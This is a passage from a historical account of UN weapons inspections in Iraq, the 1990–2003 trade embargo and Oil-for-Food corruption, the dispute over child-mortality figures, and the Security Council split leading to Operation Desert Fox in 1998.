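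Individual governments often told Ekéus what to do. He listened, but said they would have to take a joint decision if they wanted to force him. When Aziz visited Moscow, Paris or Beijing to argue that Iraq had accounted for everything, Ekéus afterwards rang that country's ambassador or travelled there himself to answer Aziz's claims. He kept reminding the Iraqis of the promise of oil sales. He used threats sparingly, and The Conversation credits him with making them credible without exhausting the Council's patience, so that Iraq often gave in before any air strike.

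The method depended heavily on the White House. In July 1992 a single American request ruined a threat, and in January 1993 Bush had to go to two allied governments to overrule their ambassadors. The method also became harder to use. In 1996, when Iraq obstructed interviews, Council members asked Ekéus why the interviews were worth a crisis. That year he and Aziz agreed on special rules for entering sites that Iraq called sensitive. According to the Washington Institute, the United States and other allies complained that this was in effect a concession. Ekéus also noticed that Iraq was promising future oil business to governments that took its side, and he suspected that some of them were receptive.

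### What the inspectors found and destroyed

The table gives the main items whose destruction UNSCOM supervised, as UNSCOM (1998) listed them in March 1998. Most of the destruction had taken place several years earlier.

| Area | Destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision |
|---|---|
| Missiles | 48 operational long-range missiles |
| Missile launchers | 6 mobile launchers, 28 operational fixed pads and 32 pads under construction |
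| Missile warheads | 14 conventional and 30 chemical |
| Chemical munitions | 38,537, filled and empty |
| Chemical warfare agent | 690 tonnes |
| Ingredients for chemical agents | More than 3,000 tonnes |
| Chemical production equipment | 426 pieces |
| Biological weapons | The whole of Al-Hakam, the main production plant, and equipment from other sites |

About 100 experts from 23 countries spent two years destroying the declared chemical stockpile, according to the UN summary *Nearly half a million liters of chemical warfare agents destroyed*. They finished in mid-1994.

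Iraq's first nuclear declaration ran to a few paragraphs and listed only what the IAEA already knew about. The agency's team went on to find tonnes of undeclared nuclear material and many secret facilities. By the end of 1991 the team was destroying gas centrifuges, machines for enriching uranium, and major nuclear buildings were blown up in April and May 1992. Removing the highly enriched uranium from Iraq was awkward because environmental groups in France and Russia objected to importing what they called nuclear waste. Kelley estimates that the nuclear inspections took about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995.

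Kelley also thinks the team destroyed some things too soon. It feared the Council might end the inspections at any moment, so it broke up centrifuge parts before anyone had studied them properly. This removed the danger but also destroyed evidence of how far Iraq's engineers had got.

### The biological programme and the chicken farm

The biological programme was smaller than the others and Iraq hid it better, denying for four years that it existed. In December 1994 UNSCOM told the Council that it suspected Iraq had such a programme. Its best lead was growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq's hospitals needed about 200 kilograms a year, but Iraq imported 39 tons in 1988, according to the online encyclopaedia article *United Nations Special Commission*. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for war, but still denied putting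 them into weapons.

On 20 June, less than two weeks before that admission, UNSCOM had reported that it had a good overall picture of Iraq's missile and chemical programmes and that their essential capabilities were gone, according to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*. Iraq seemed close to satisfying the inspectors on everything except biology.

In August, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government, presumably afraid of what he would reveal, took Ekéus to a chicken farm that belonged to Kamel and handed over a large cache of documents hidden there. The inspectors had already forced Iraq's first admission about its biological programme, and the government itself supplied the farm documents, so the common account that a defector exposed the programme gives Kamel too much credit.

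The new material was still a shock. Iraq now admitted that its biological programme had been much larger than it had said and had filled bombs and missile warheads. It also admitted making more of the nerve agent VX than it had declared, building its own missile engines and experimenting with radiological weapons. In a letter that August, it acknowledged a deliberate effort to hide banned items and documents. UNSCOM's *Disarmament* (1999) concluded that Iraq had "very substantially misled" the inspectors for four years and had continued banned activities even under monitoring. UNSCOM had to withdraw favourable findings that it had based largely on Iraq's word. In 1996 it supervised the destruction of Al-Hakam.

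### What the inspectors could not prove

After August 1995, UNSCOM stopped accepting Iraqi declarations without documents or physical remains to support each claim. To account for Iraq's missiles, inspectors started from the 819 Scuds it had bought from the Soviet Union. They subtracted those fired in war, after checking the numbers with Israel and the coalition, and asked for records of every test launch. Then they tried to inspect the remains of the rest.

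This worked best where a foreign supplier had kept records. For chemical weapons, the totals often rested on Iraq's declarations, and UNSCOM acknowledged that it had not verified all of them. Iraq said, for example, that it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent soon after the war. For biological weapons, UNSCOM could not draw up a balance because it did not trust the figures for how much Iraq had made or destroyed. Iraq had also destroyed many weapons in secret in 1991.

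Nuclear weapons were easier to rule out because they require large plants and rare materials. A few warheads or a small stock of anthrax could fit in a truck, and Iraq did use trucks to keep equipment away from the inspectors. Finding a building empty therefore proved little, as inspectors had learned at the Agriculture Ministry. American-led investigators found no remaining stockpiles after the 2003 invasion, so the inspections and Iraq's secret destruction of its own weapons had together removed far more than UNSCOM could confirm at the time.

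The reverse veto made this gap damaging for Iraq. After 1995 UNSCOM would not vouch for Iraq's disarmament without proof, and any permanent member that wanted to keep the oil embargo could cite the items still missing.

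## 1990–2003: the trade embargo and why support for it fell

The Security Council imposed its trade embargo in August 1990 to get Iraq out of Kuwait, and kept it after the war to make Iraq disarm. The embargo lasted until May 2003, more than four years after UNSCOM's inspectors had left. By then several of Iraq's neighbours were trading with it openly, and the Iraqi government had earned billions of dollars that the Council had meant to deny it.

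### A ban that only a vote could end

Resolution 661 banned nearly all trade and financial dealings with Iraq. Under paragraph 22 of Resolution 687, the UN Security Council would lift the ban on Iraqi exports only once it agreed that Iraq had disarmed. Any permanent member could therefore keep the ban in place by blocking that agreement, a power known as a reverse veto.

In August 1990, the United States needed China, France and the Soviet Union not to veto the embargo. From April 1991, either the United States or Britain could keep it in place even if the other fourteen members of the Security Council thought Iraq had done enough.

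If the embargo had had an expiry date, the Council would have had to vote to renew it, and Russia or France could have ended it by vetoing renewal. Washington and London would have had less control, but they would also have had to keep persuading the other members that the embargo was justified. The reverse veto let them keep the embargo in force without doing so, and support for it could fall for years while its legal force stayed the same.

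Paragraph 22 also required Iraq to complete every disarmament task, so Iraq could expect no relief for finishing the nuclear part while questions about anthrax remained. The Council had promised regular reviews, but these changed nothing unless members agreed on a new decision.

There was a second kind of veto in the sanctions committee, which ran the embargo from day to day. All fifteen Council members sat on it, and soon after August 1990 they decided to act only by unanimous consent, which gave even elected members a veto. The minutes do not make clear why they chose this rule, according to *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), the report of the UN-appointed Independent Inquiry Committee under Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. When the sanctions committee learned of a violation, it was required to act only if the violation involved illegal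 arms.

### Oil for food

Resolution 687 let Iraq import food, but without oil exports Iraq had little money to pay for it. In 1991 the Council twice offered to let Iraq sell some oil to buy food and medicine. Iraq refused, saying the terms infringed its sovereignty. The Independent Inquiry Committee concluded that Iraq's leaders actually refused because they feared a relief programme would reduce the pressure on the Council to lift the embargo altogether.

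By early 1995 some Council members wanted to cut the sanctions back sharply. The United States and others responded with Resolution 986, an oil-for-food offer that they designed to be easier for Iraq to accept. The offer was both a humanitarian concession and a way to save the embargo. Iraq agreed to negotiate only after Hussein Kamel's defection that August had ended any prospect of the sanctions being lifted soon. The two sides reached agreement in May 1996, after some fifty meetings. Iraq shipped its first oil under the programme in December, and the first goods arrived the following March.

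Iraq never legally received the oil money. A company that wanted to buy oil registered with the UN through its own government and negotiated a contract with Iraq's state oil marketing organization. UN oil experts worked out a price formula each month, and the sanctions committee had to approve it. The buyer then paid into a UN-controlled escrow account at the French bank BNP.

The Council decided how to divide the proceeds of Iraq's oil sales. At first, 53 per cent paid for civilian goods in central and southern Iraq, where the Iraqi government distributed them, and 13 per cent went to the Kurdish north, where UN agencies distributed the goods. War compensation took 30 per cent, later cut to 25, and the Council gave most of the difference to the centre and south. The weapons inspectors received 0.8 per cent.

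To import goods, an Iraqi ministry chose a supplier and signed a contract for items on a plan that the Secretary-General had approved. UN staff checked the price and sent the contract to the sanctions committee. Any member could stop the sale by placing a hold, but if none objected within a set time, it could go ahead. The committee later let UN staff approve many routine contracts, but still reviewed those for civilian goods with possible military uses. Inspectors checked the cargo at the border before the bank BNP paid the supplier.

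The Oil-for-Food Programme grew far beyond food and medicine. The Council first let Iraq sell $2 billion of oil every six months, raised the limit to $5.256 billion in February 1998, and removed it in December 1999. By 2003 the programme covered 24 sectors, including housing, culture and sport. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought $34.5 billion of goods from 3,614 companies, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005).

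The Council only ever authorized the programme for about six months at a time, so if the Council did not act, relief would lapse and the embargo would continue.

### Surcharges, kickbacks and smuggling

The UN let Iraq choose its own customers and suppliers, as oil exporters normally do. Iraq used this freedom first to reward friends and later to collect money in secret. In 2000 it began demanding a surcharge on every barrel, which buyers paid into Iraqi-controlled accounts in Jordan and Lebanon or in cash at Iraqi embassies. Iraq then raised the surcharge to fifty cents a barrel and proposed an official oil price low enough for buyers to afford it. The UN rejected that price, and Iraq's legal oil trade stopped for the first twelve days of December. Many regular customers stayed away afterwards, and the programme lost more than $2 billion of expected revenue in three months. Iraq then lowered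 the surcharge, and a few traders bought much of the oil through shell companies.

Kickbacks on imports brought Iraq about seven times as much as its surcharges on oil sales. From mid-1999 it charged suppliers inflated fees for transport from the port of Umm Qasr, and from August 2000 its ministries demanded about another 10 per cent on every contract. Suppliers raised their prices to cover the payments, so the money came from the escrow account. Funds that the Council had reserved for civilian goods therefore reached the Iraqi government as cash it could spend on anything.

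The table gives the Independent Inquiry Committee's estimates of Iraq's illicit income.

| Source of income | Before the programme | During the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Oil sales to Jordan | $2.6 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Oil sales to Syria | – | $3.1 billion |
| Oil sales to Turkey | – | $0.8 billion |
| Oil sales to Egypt | – | Under $0.1 billion |
| Other border trade | – | $1.0 billion |
| Kickbacks on imports | – | $1.6 billion |
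| Surcharges on oil | – | $0.2 billion |
| Total | $2.6 billion | $10.2 billion |

More than four fifths of the money Iraq made during the programme came from oil sold outside it, and the UN's inspectors had no mandate to check those sales.

The Independent Inquiry Committee linked surcharges to the contracts of 139 oil buyers and kickbacks to those of 2,253 suppliers, more than half of the companies in each group. It cautioned that a listed company might not have known about the payment, since an agent or a later buyer might have made it. It also found that Benon Sevan, the UN official who ran the programme, had secretly asked Iraq for oil allocations and profited from them. According to the United Nations, Volcker stressed the "politicization of the process" as much as individual corruption when he presented the findings to member states.

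The sanctions committee knew about much of this at the time. UN oil experts warned that "practically all" of Iraq's oil was going to contract holders who took no part in shipping or financing it. Russia, whose companies bought the most, answered that there was no proof of surcharges, and the committee could not take further action without unanimity. In 2001 and 2002 UN staff sent the committee at least seventy reports questioning prices in import contracts. Members appear to have placed a hold on only one of those contracts because of its price.

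The United States and Britain used the same rule to reduce the surcharges. From October 2001 they withheld approval of the oil price until tankers had loaded. They could then match the price to the market, which left buyers little margin to pay Iraq. China and Russia objected but could not force an approval. Iraq dropped the surcharge in September 2002. The tactic also hurt the relief programme because it kept buyers away. Oil sales under the programme fell from 620 million barrels in 2001 to 462 million in 2002, though the pricing dispute may not explain all of the drop.

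### Neighbours and favoured partners

Jordan, Syria and Turkey bore more of the embargo's cost than most states. Article 50 of the UN Charter lets countries harmed by sanctions ask the Council for help, and Jordan repeatedly asked for permission to import Iraqi oil. The sanctions committee "took note" of Jordan's intention without approving or refusing it, and Jordan went on to buy nearly $6 billion of oil. Turkey made a similar request in 1996. The committee put off an answer for several years and then took the request off its agenda, while the trade continued.

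The United States tolerated both cases but objected when Syria did the same. Syria and Iraq reopened an old pipeline in November 2000, and newspapers reported it widely. France and Russia were reluctant to act, and the committee could not agree even to send Syria a letter asking about the pipeline. In 2002 Syria joined the Council as an elected member, which gave it a seat on the sanctions committee and the power to block any inquiry into its own imports.

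Enforcement worked better at sea than on land. An American-led naval force patrolled the Persian Gulf and, with diplomatic pressure and some help from Iran, cut smuggling there considerably. On land, enforcement depended on governments that were losing money because of the embargo. In 1990 and 1991, richer countries had promised Jordan and Turkey aid for a crisis that lasted months, but the embargo continued for twelve more years.

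Russia, France and China gained through legal contracts. Iraq favoured companies from countries it thought sympathetic, above all permanent members of the Council. Russian companies bought almost a third of the oil, and French companies bought the next largest share. Iraq also tried selling to American companies, hoping to soften Washington's attitude, but gave up in 1998. About 36 per cent of the oil still reached the United States through intermediaries.

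Trade with Iraq does not fully explain how governments voted on the sanctions. Iraq chose partners that already wanted the sanctions eased, and its sales to American companies had not changed American policy. France joined Britain in sponsoring drafts that would have tightened the rules for oil buyers, which is hard to explain if Iraq had bought French support. Russia's refusal to accept the evidence of surcharges did protect Russian companies, however. By 2001 any government proposing to tighten the embargo was asking others to give up business they had come to rely on.

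### The dispute over child deaths

Many opponents of the embargo believed that it had killed 500,000 children. The figure came from a 1999 survey by UNICEF, the UN children's fund. Analysts used data from about 24,000 households in the centre and south of Iraq to calculate that deaths of children under five there had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in 1984–1989 to 131 in 1994–1999. UNICEF's director said that there would have been 500,000 fewer deaths in 1991–1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it had in the 1980s. The figure therefore compared actual deaths with a hypothetical trend, and it did not separate the effects of sanctions from those of war and government policy.

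Dyson and Cetorelli argue in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (2017) that the reported rise in child mortality was fabricated. Saddam Hussein's government had supplied the survey's interviewers in the centre and south. A panel of experts checked the survey at the time and found no problems. But after the government fell in 2003, researchers carried out three more large surveys, in 2004, 2006 and 2011, asking women throughout Iraq for full histories of their children's births and deaths. All three put child mortality in 1995–2000 at around 40 per 1,000, and showed a slight rise in 1991 but no sustained jump.

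Mothers may fail to report children who died long ago, which would make the later rates too low. The organizers of the 2004 survey suspected this and interviewed every household again, but the rates stayed low. The 1999 survey's results from the Kurdish north also suggest fraud. UNICEF supervised the survey directly there, and the same questionnaire showed child mortality falling quickly after 1991. However, the north differed in other ways, since Iraqi troops had withdrawn from it. Dyson and Cetorelli infer the fraud from the mismatch between the surveys, and cannot show who altered the data or whether it happened during the interviews or afterwards.

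An earlier warning about using government field staff came from a small survey in Baghdad in 1995, which led its researchers to suggest that sanctions had killed 567,000 children. When one of the researchers went back with international supervisors and Jordanian interviewers, many of the mothers did not confirm the deaths recorded in the survey. The correction, published in 1997, attracted little notice.

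Not everyone accepts the revision. *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, a response from the advocacy group GICJ, describes Iraqis holding funeral processions for children almost daily. Such accounts convey real grief but cannot establish a national death rate. Demographers had also disagreed. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* cites one estimate of 380,000 to 480,000 extra child deaths from the war and sanctions in 1991–1998, and another of no more than 68,000 in 1991–1996. Surveys taken since 2003 make the higher range very hard to defend, and in 2009 the UN quietly changed its own estimates of Iraqi child mortality.

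Iraqis clearly suffered hardship under the embargo. Iraq had imported about 70 per cent of its food before the embargo, and wartime bombing had damaged its water, sewage and electricity systems, which were hard to repair without imports. According to *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq*, malnutrition increased among young children, medical supplies ran short and dirty water spread disease. Iraq's health ministry calculated in 2003 that funds for health care had fallen by 90 per cent during the 1990s. Income per head had already dropped by more than half before the embargo, during the war with Iran. Food rationing, and later the oil-for-food programme, probably prevented worse hardship.

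Sanctions elsewhere are of limited help in judging the Iraqi case. *Effects of international sanctions on age specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025) compared 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. It found that sanctions imposed by the United States or the European Union without the UN raised death rates, especially among small children, but found no statistical evidence that UN sanctions did. The UN result is an average, and few UN embargoes have been as sweeping as the one on Iraq.

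Governments had to act on what they believed at the time, and for years the best available survey seemed to show that Iraqi children were dying at a catastrophic rate. Supporters of the 2003 invasion used the same figures. In 2010 the former British prime minister Tony Blair cited a child mortality rate of 130 per 1,000 as proof that removing Saddam Hussein had saved children's lives.

### How far the embargo contained Iraq

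A few months before the invasion, Cortright, Lopez and Millar (2002) argued in *Winning Without War* for continuing the embargo. They estimated that it had kept more than $150 billion of oil revenue out of the Iraqi government's control. By US State Department estimates, Iraqi military spending had fallen from $22.5 billion in 1990 to about $1.2 billion a year in the late 1990s. Iraq had also imported over $50 billion less in arms than it would have at its 1980s rate. Smuggling brought in $1.5 billion to $3 billion a year, which they considered too little to pay for a large military programme. They thought the UN still controlled about 85 per cent of Iraq's oil revenue.

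The comparison with 1990 makes the embargo look somewhat more effective than it was, because Iraq had just built up an enormous army and was occupying Kuwait at the time. But the broad point has held up, since Iraq did not replace the tanks and aircraft it lost in 1991.

In *Show of Farce*, Clawson (1998) agreed that sanctions restricted conventional arms but argued that they could do little about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Those programmes needed only small amounts of equipment, which only an expert could tell from civilian goods. More than 1,000 trucks a day were crossing the Turkish border, and UN staff could inspect at most 40. Clawson concluded that only a new government in Baghdad would solve the problem, and proposed that Washington seriously consider arming the opposition.

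American investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion, so the gaps Clawson described had not led to the rearmament he feared. The embargo was only partly responsible, because inspectors and Iraq itself had destroyed the old weapons. It mainly made rebuilding expensive and slow. With full access to its oil money, the government would have had far more freedom to try to rearm.

The embargo was nevertheless getting weaker. The Independent Inquiry Committee estimated how much oil Iraq had available to smuggle each year by subtracting legal exports and domestic use from production. Its estimate rose from 39 million barrels in 1997 to 152 million in 2002. On those figures, the share of Iraq's oil exports that escaped UN control grew from about 14 per cent to about 25 per cent. Iraq sold smuggled oil cheaply, so smuggling's share of oil revenue was smaller, but it was also growing. The embargo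 still contained Iraq in 2002, but it would probably have become less effective each year if the neighbours' trade had kept growing.

### The reform of 2001 and 2002

In 2001 the United States and Britain proposed replacing the general embargo with "smart sanctions", which would target weapons and the government's income instead of the whole economy. Iraq would be able to import civilian goods much more freely. In return, the Council would bring all of Iraq's border trade under control, including the oil going to Jordan, Syria and Turkey.

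The plan addressed the two main complaints about the embargo, that it hurt ordinary Iraqis and that it was being evaded. But China, France and Russia opposed the new border controls, and the neighbouring states did not want to give up cheap oil and a profitable market. In May 2002 the Council unanimously adopted a narrower version, Resolution 1409. It lifted the restrictions on ordinary civilian imports and kept the arms embargo, the escrow account and the review of goods with possible military uses.

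The Council had agreed only to the half of the reform that required no sacrifice from its members. The change made the embargo easier to defend on humanitarian grounds, but Iraq's pipeline to Syria stayed open. That October, Cortright and colleagues were still urging the Council to bring the pipeline under UN control, post monitors on the borders and offer Iraq's trading partners incentives to cooperate. Those incentives would have had to compete with several billion dollars of trade, and the best time to offer them was probably in the early 1990s, before the trade grew.

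Resolution 1409 also left paragraph 22 unchanged, so Iraq still could not end the oil sanctions without the consent of both the United States and Britain. The Council lifted the embargo on 22 May 2003, while American and British troops were occupying the country, without ever having found that Iraq had disarmed.

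## 1997–1999: the split in the Council and the bombing of December 1998

As the embargo lost support in the region, the Security Council also became less willing to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors. In June 1997 all fifteen members voted to warn Iraq. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq without a Council vote. The inspectors left just before the attack and did not return for almost four years.

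### From unanimity to five abstentions

Iraq blocked UNSCOM teams on 10 and 12 June 1997. The first draft of the Council's response would have imposed new sanctions, and Egypt's ambassador said Egypt would have opposed it, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *3792nd Meeting* (1997). The sponsors removed the sanctions, and the Council unanimously passed Resolution 1115 on 21 June. In it, the Council demanded access, postponed its regular reviews of the embargo until October, and threatened measures against the officials responsible if Iraq did not comply.

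The postponement made little difference to Iraq, since the American delegate said there was no possibility that the reviews would have changed the sanctions. China voted in favour but called even the postponement unfair. Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, was pleased that the consensus did not rest on "the logic of punishment". The members had agreed to a warning because they had put off deciding whether to impose a penalty.

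That question came back in October, when Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat who had replaced Ekéus as head of UNSCOM, reported that Iraq had kept inspectors out of three sites since the June resolution. He also reported that most inspections had gone ahead unhindered and that UNSCOM had made progress on missiles and chemical weapons. Governments on both sides could find support in his report.

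Britain, the United States and seven other members proposed a resolution threatening travel bans on the officials responsible. It passed as Resolution 1134, with five abstentions. According to the United Nations' record, China opposed using sanctions as a threat, Egypt opposed any additional sanctions, and Kenya thought the text gave Iraq too little credit. France complained that the wording implied the Council had already imposed new penalties. Russia objected to a clause, added the night before, under which the Council would start listing officials before it had decided to ban them. Russia also wanted the text to mention a favourable IAEA report, because it regarded the nuclear file as almost closed.

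Lavrov offered to keep negotiating, and France pointed out that Butler himself had asked for a united response. The sponsors already had ten votes and preferred a firm text to unanimity. As a result, Iraq learned that three permanent members would not support even the threat of a travel ban.

Six days later Iraq set conditions on its cooperation, barred UNSCOM's American staff from working and implicitly threatened the commission's reconnaissance aircraft. On 12 November all fifteen Council members voted to impose the travel ban (United Nations, 1997), including five that had declined to threaten it less than three weeks before. Those five probably changed their position because Iraq was now trying to choose the UN's inspectors by nationality, which was much harder to excuse than a dispute over access to particular buildings.

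### What France, Russia and China wanted

Russia and France had business deals with Iraq that could go ahead only once the sanctions ended, as the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, noted in December 1998. Russian and French companies therefore had a reason to want the sanctions lifted altogether, but both governments also had political aims.

Russia wanted the Council to close each weapons file as the inspectors finished it, starting with the nuclear one, so that Iraq would gain something by complying. It also insisted that only the Council could decide to use force, because its veto there gave it an influence it did not have over decisions made in Washington. China shared this view of the Council's authority and put more emphasis on Iraq's sovereignty and its "legitimate security concerns".

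France was closer to the American position on who was to blame, but it wanted a different policy. After the bombing, its foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, proposed to stop examining Iraq's past weapons and watch for future ones. The economic embargo would end, and UNSCOM would become a long-term monitoring body. Arms Control Today's *UNSCOM Future Uncertain After Strikes on Iraq* judged that this meant accepting that Iraq would keep some of its banned capabilities. Since American investigators later found no stockpiles, the French plan would have been less risky than it looked. But Iraq rejected it too, insisting that sanctions end before any talk of monitoring.

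### The presidential sites and "severest consequences"

In 1997 Iraq began to declare whole categories of sites, some of them very large, closed to inspectors. The dispute came to centre on eight presidential sites, including the Republican Palace in Baghdad. A UN team mapped them in February 1998 and found that they covered 31.5 square kilometres in all, about a third of it artificial lakes. The team found mainly guesthouses and villas behind high walls or fences, with large office buildings only at the Republican Palace.

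The United States was ready to bomb Iraq over inspectors' access when UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad and signed a memorandum with Tariq Aziz on 23 February 1998. Iraq again promised inspectors immediate and unrestricted access everywhere. In return, senior diplomats would accompany the experts into the eight presidential sites, while UNSCOM's normal procedures would apply in the rest of the country. UNSCOM undertook to respect Iraq's concerns about security, sovereignty and dignity, and Annan promised to bring the lifting of sanctions to the Council's full attention. Inspectors gained entry to places that Iraq had closed, but they could hardly arrive at the eight sites by surprise because they first had to assemble the diplomats.

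Britain and Japan then drafted a resolution to endorse the deal and warn Iraq against breaking it. They first threatened the "severest consequences", then softened this to "very severe consequences" to win over other members, according to the Associated Press' *Security Council Clash over Iraq Resolution* (1998). The final text restored "severest". But the United States got its vote only after accepting a paragraph keeping the Council "actively seized" of the matter to ensure that Iraq complied. Diplomats pressed for those words so that Washington could not treat the resolution as permission for an automatic attack, the news agency IPS reported.

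Resolution 1154 passed unanimously on 2 March. In the debate, which the United Nations summarized, one government after another put its own reading on record:

- Brazil said that only the Council could decide whether the 1991 ceasefire still held. It noted that the sponsors had promised not to imply any automatic authorization of force.
- Kenya said it was voting in favour because of those promises.
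- China said the resolution did not automatically authorize force, whether or not Iraq violated it.
- Russia said that the Council would have to consider and decide on any further action.
- France attached particular importance to the absence of any reference to automaticity.
- Japan, a sponsor, said the text did not address automaticity.

The American ambassador, Bill Richardson, disagreed, saying the resolution made it clear that "any member state can take unilateral action" over a grievous violation (Dixon, *US claims right to attack Iraq*). The United States also maintained that resolutions passed since 1991 already gave it enough authority, another use of the revival argument. American officials pointed out that nothing in the new text forbade force (Jamestown Foundation, *UN Resolution Leaves Washington Frustrated*).

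Richardson's reading is hard to reconcile with the assurances the sponsors gave to Brazil and Kenya. But those assurances were not in the resolution, and the Council could not make the United States honour them.

### Iraq stops the inspections

On 5 August 1998 Iraq suspended inspections but let UNSCOM continue monitoring known sites. On 9 September the Council, again unanimously, adopted Resolution 1194, which suspended sanctions reviews until inspections resumed. As an incentive, the Council also promised a "comprehensive review" of Iraq's record once Iraq was cooperating fully. When the Council's plan for that review did not provide for lifting sanctions immediately or automatically, Iraq blocked the monitoring as well, on 31 October.

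On 5 November the Council unanimously condemned Iraq, but again imposed no new penalty. The United States and Britain prepared to attack. Iraq promised complete cooperation on 14 November, and President Bill Clinton called off the air strikes at the last moment. The two governments indicated that they would act without returning to the Council if Iraq broke this promise.

### Butler's report and the attack

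Inspectors went back to work on 18 November. On 15 December the Council received two reports on the four weeks since. The IAEA reported that it had received the cooperation it needed. Butler's report was mixed, but he concluded that Iraq had not kept its promise. He wrote that Iraq had refused to hand over documents, offered nothing new on its biological weapons or the nerve agent VX, and obstructed or blocked some inspections. Iraq answered that Butler was complaining of five incidents in 300 operations, and that one of them was only a request to respect the Muslim day of prayer.

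Annan offered the Council three options. It could find that there was no basis yet for the comprehensive review, give Iraq more time, or hold the review anyway to establish what the inspectors had achieved since 1991. Members were discussing these options in private on 16 December when they learned that the attack had begun.

According to Arms Control Today, Washington and London had given the order to strike on 13 December, two days before Butler reported, because they expected his findings to be negative. Russia and China called for Butler's removal, and officials cited in press reports alleged that he had worked with the Americans. Butler replied that his report "danced to nobody's tune". The early order shows that the Council's deliberations did not affect the decision to strike, but it does not prove collusion, since anyone following the inspections could have predicted most of Butler's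 complaints.

Just before the bombing, Butler withdrew his staff without asking the Council. Many people later believed that Iraq had expelled them, a mistake that the media-criticism group FAIR found repeatedly in one newspaper. EBSCO's *Iraq Disarmament Crisis Climaxes in Air Strikes* attributes the withdrawal to instructions from the Clinton administration. The IAEA relied on UNSCOM for transport and supplies, so its inspectors had to leave too, although they had no complaint about Iraq's cooperation.

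At the Council's meeting that night, the United States and Britain said that existing resolutions authorized the attack. Japan was the only other member to support the strikes outright. Portugal and Slovenia mostly blamed Iraq, while France deplored the situation without condemning its allies. Russia asked what right the two countries had to act as "a world policeman", and China called the attack groundless. Brazil, Costa Rica and Kenya said that only the Council could authorize force.

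Sweden's position was the most awkward for Washington. Its ambassador, Hans Dahlgren, agreed that Iraq was to blame and said he would have been ready to support a Council decision to use force as a last resort, but nobody had asked him to vote on one. Although Russia or China would very probably have vetoed a resolution, the United States and Britain gave up the open support of members that shared their view of Iraq when they chose not to seek a vote.

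### Operation Desert Fox

The bombing lasted 70 hours, from 16 to 19 December. American and British forces fired 415 cruise missiles and dropped about 600 bombs. *Operation DESERT FOX* (Conversino, 2005) gives a count of the sites they struck.

| Type of target | Sites struck |
|---|---|
| Air defences | 32 |
| Command and control | 20 |
| Security forces and facilities | 18 |
| Weapons industry | 11 |
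| Republican Guard headquarters and barracks | 9 |
| Airfields | 6 |
| Oil refinery | 1 |
| Total | 97 |

The official aim was to "degrade" Iraq's weapons programmes and "diminish" its ability to threaten its neighbours. Only 11 of the 97 sites were weapons plants, nearly all of them for missiles. The American commander, General Anthony Zinni, reasoned that Iraq could easily hide finished weapons, and that bombing factories with civilian uses would be a waste of time because chemical and biological agents were so easy to make. Planners also wanted to avoid releasing poison near civilians. They concentrated on missile equipment that Iraq could not easily replace under the embargo, and they knew where to find it because UNSCOM had catalogued it.

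Nearly half the targets were command posts, security services and the Republican Guard, which protected Saddam Hussein as well as his weapons. Clinton was also openly calling for a new Iraqi government, so many reporters thought the real aim was to bring down the regime. The regime survived, although about 1,400 of its elite troops were killed, according to later reports. Red Cross spokesmen estimated that 30 to 40 people had died in and around Baghdad.

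The Pentagon judged that 85 per cent of its targets had been hit and that Iraq's missile programme had been set back by at least a year, an estimate it later raised to perhaps two. The American investigators who searched Iraq after 2003 confirmed serious damage at several missile plants, but found that missile work sped up after the inspectors left and that Iraq spent more and more on foreign parts and expertise. Former Iraqi leaders told the investigators they had been satisfied with the outcome because they preferred sanctions without inspections to sanctions with inspections.

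The operation's main drawback was that UNSCOM lost its camera monitoring of more than 300 Iraqi factories and laboratories, in exchange for setting one programme back by a year or two. The United States and Britain could reply that Iraq had already blocked inspections twice that year and would have done so again. Even so, inspectors had carried out hundreds of operations in the month before the attack, and for the next four years governments had to guess what they might have seen.

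The allies of 1991 were also increasingly divided. Saudi Arabia and Turkey refused to allow combat flights from their territory, and France stopped helping to enforce the no-fly zones. Russia recalled its ambassadors from Washington and London.

### American spying through UNSCOM

In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on the Iraqi government. There were two operations, and the evidence is stronger for one than for the other.

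In the first, scanners picked up the radio traffic of the Iraqi security services as they moved banned items out of the inspectors' way. The Clinton administration admitted this and said it had installed equipment at UNSCOM's request. American agencies gave Butler and Duelfer the parts of the traffic that concerned weapons and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. The same units guarded Saddam Hussein, so what the agencies kept was useful beyond the weapons search, and it reportedly helped the United States choose targets in December.

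The second operation had nothing to do with disarmament. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N*, reported that American technicians who built radio relays for UNSCOM's cameras in 1996 were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in the relays to intercept ordinary Iraqi army communications. Gellman's sources said the CIA had told Duelfer about the operation so that UNSCOM's staff would not interfere, but had not told Ekéus or Butler. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls. An Iranian agent in Baghdad apparently noticed the coded transmissions. British intelligence intercepted the agent's message and asked the Americans about it, but got no answer.

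Gellman relied on unnamed officials and classified documents, and the US government would neither confirm nor deny this account. Ekéus doubted it, because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relays apart and should have found anything that did not belong there. Butler was less sure, and reportedly told associates that if the account was true, he and Ekéus had "been played for suckers".

Vest and Madsen (1999) argue that such revelations "ultimately killed UNSCOM", and add that other countries, notably France and Russia, had also used inspectors as spies. The timing suggests the revelations played a smaller role, because UNSCOM had already left Iraq when the stories appeared, and Russia and China had wanted Butler removed since December. But the reports made it almost impossible for UNSCOM to return, since Iraq had long accused it of spying and now had partial confirmation from Washington.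 Butler announced in February 1999 that he would leave when his term ended in June.

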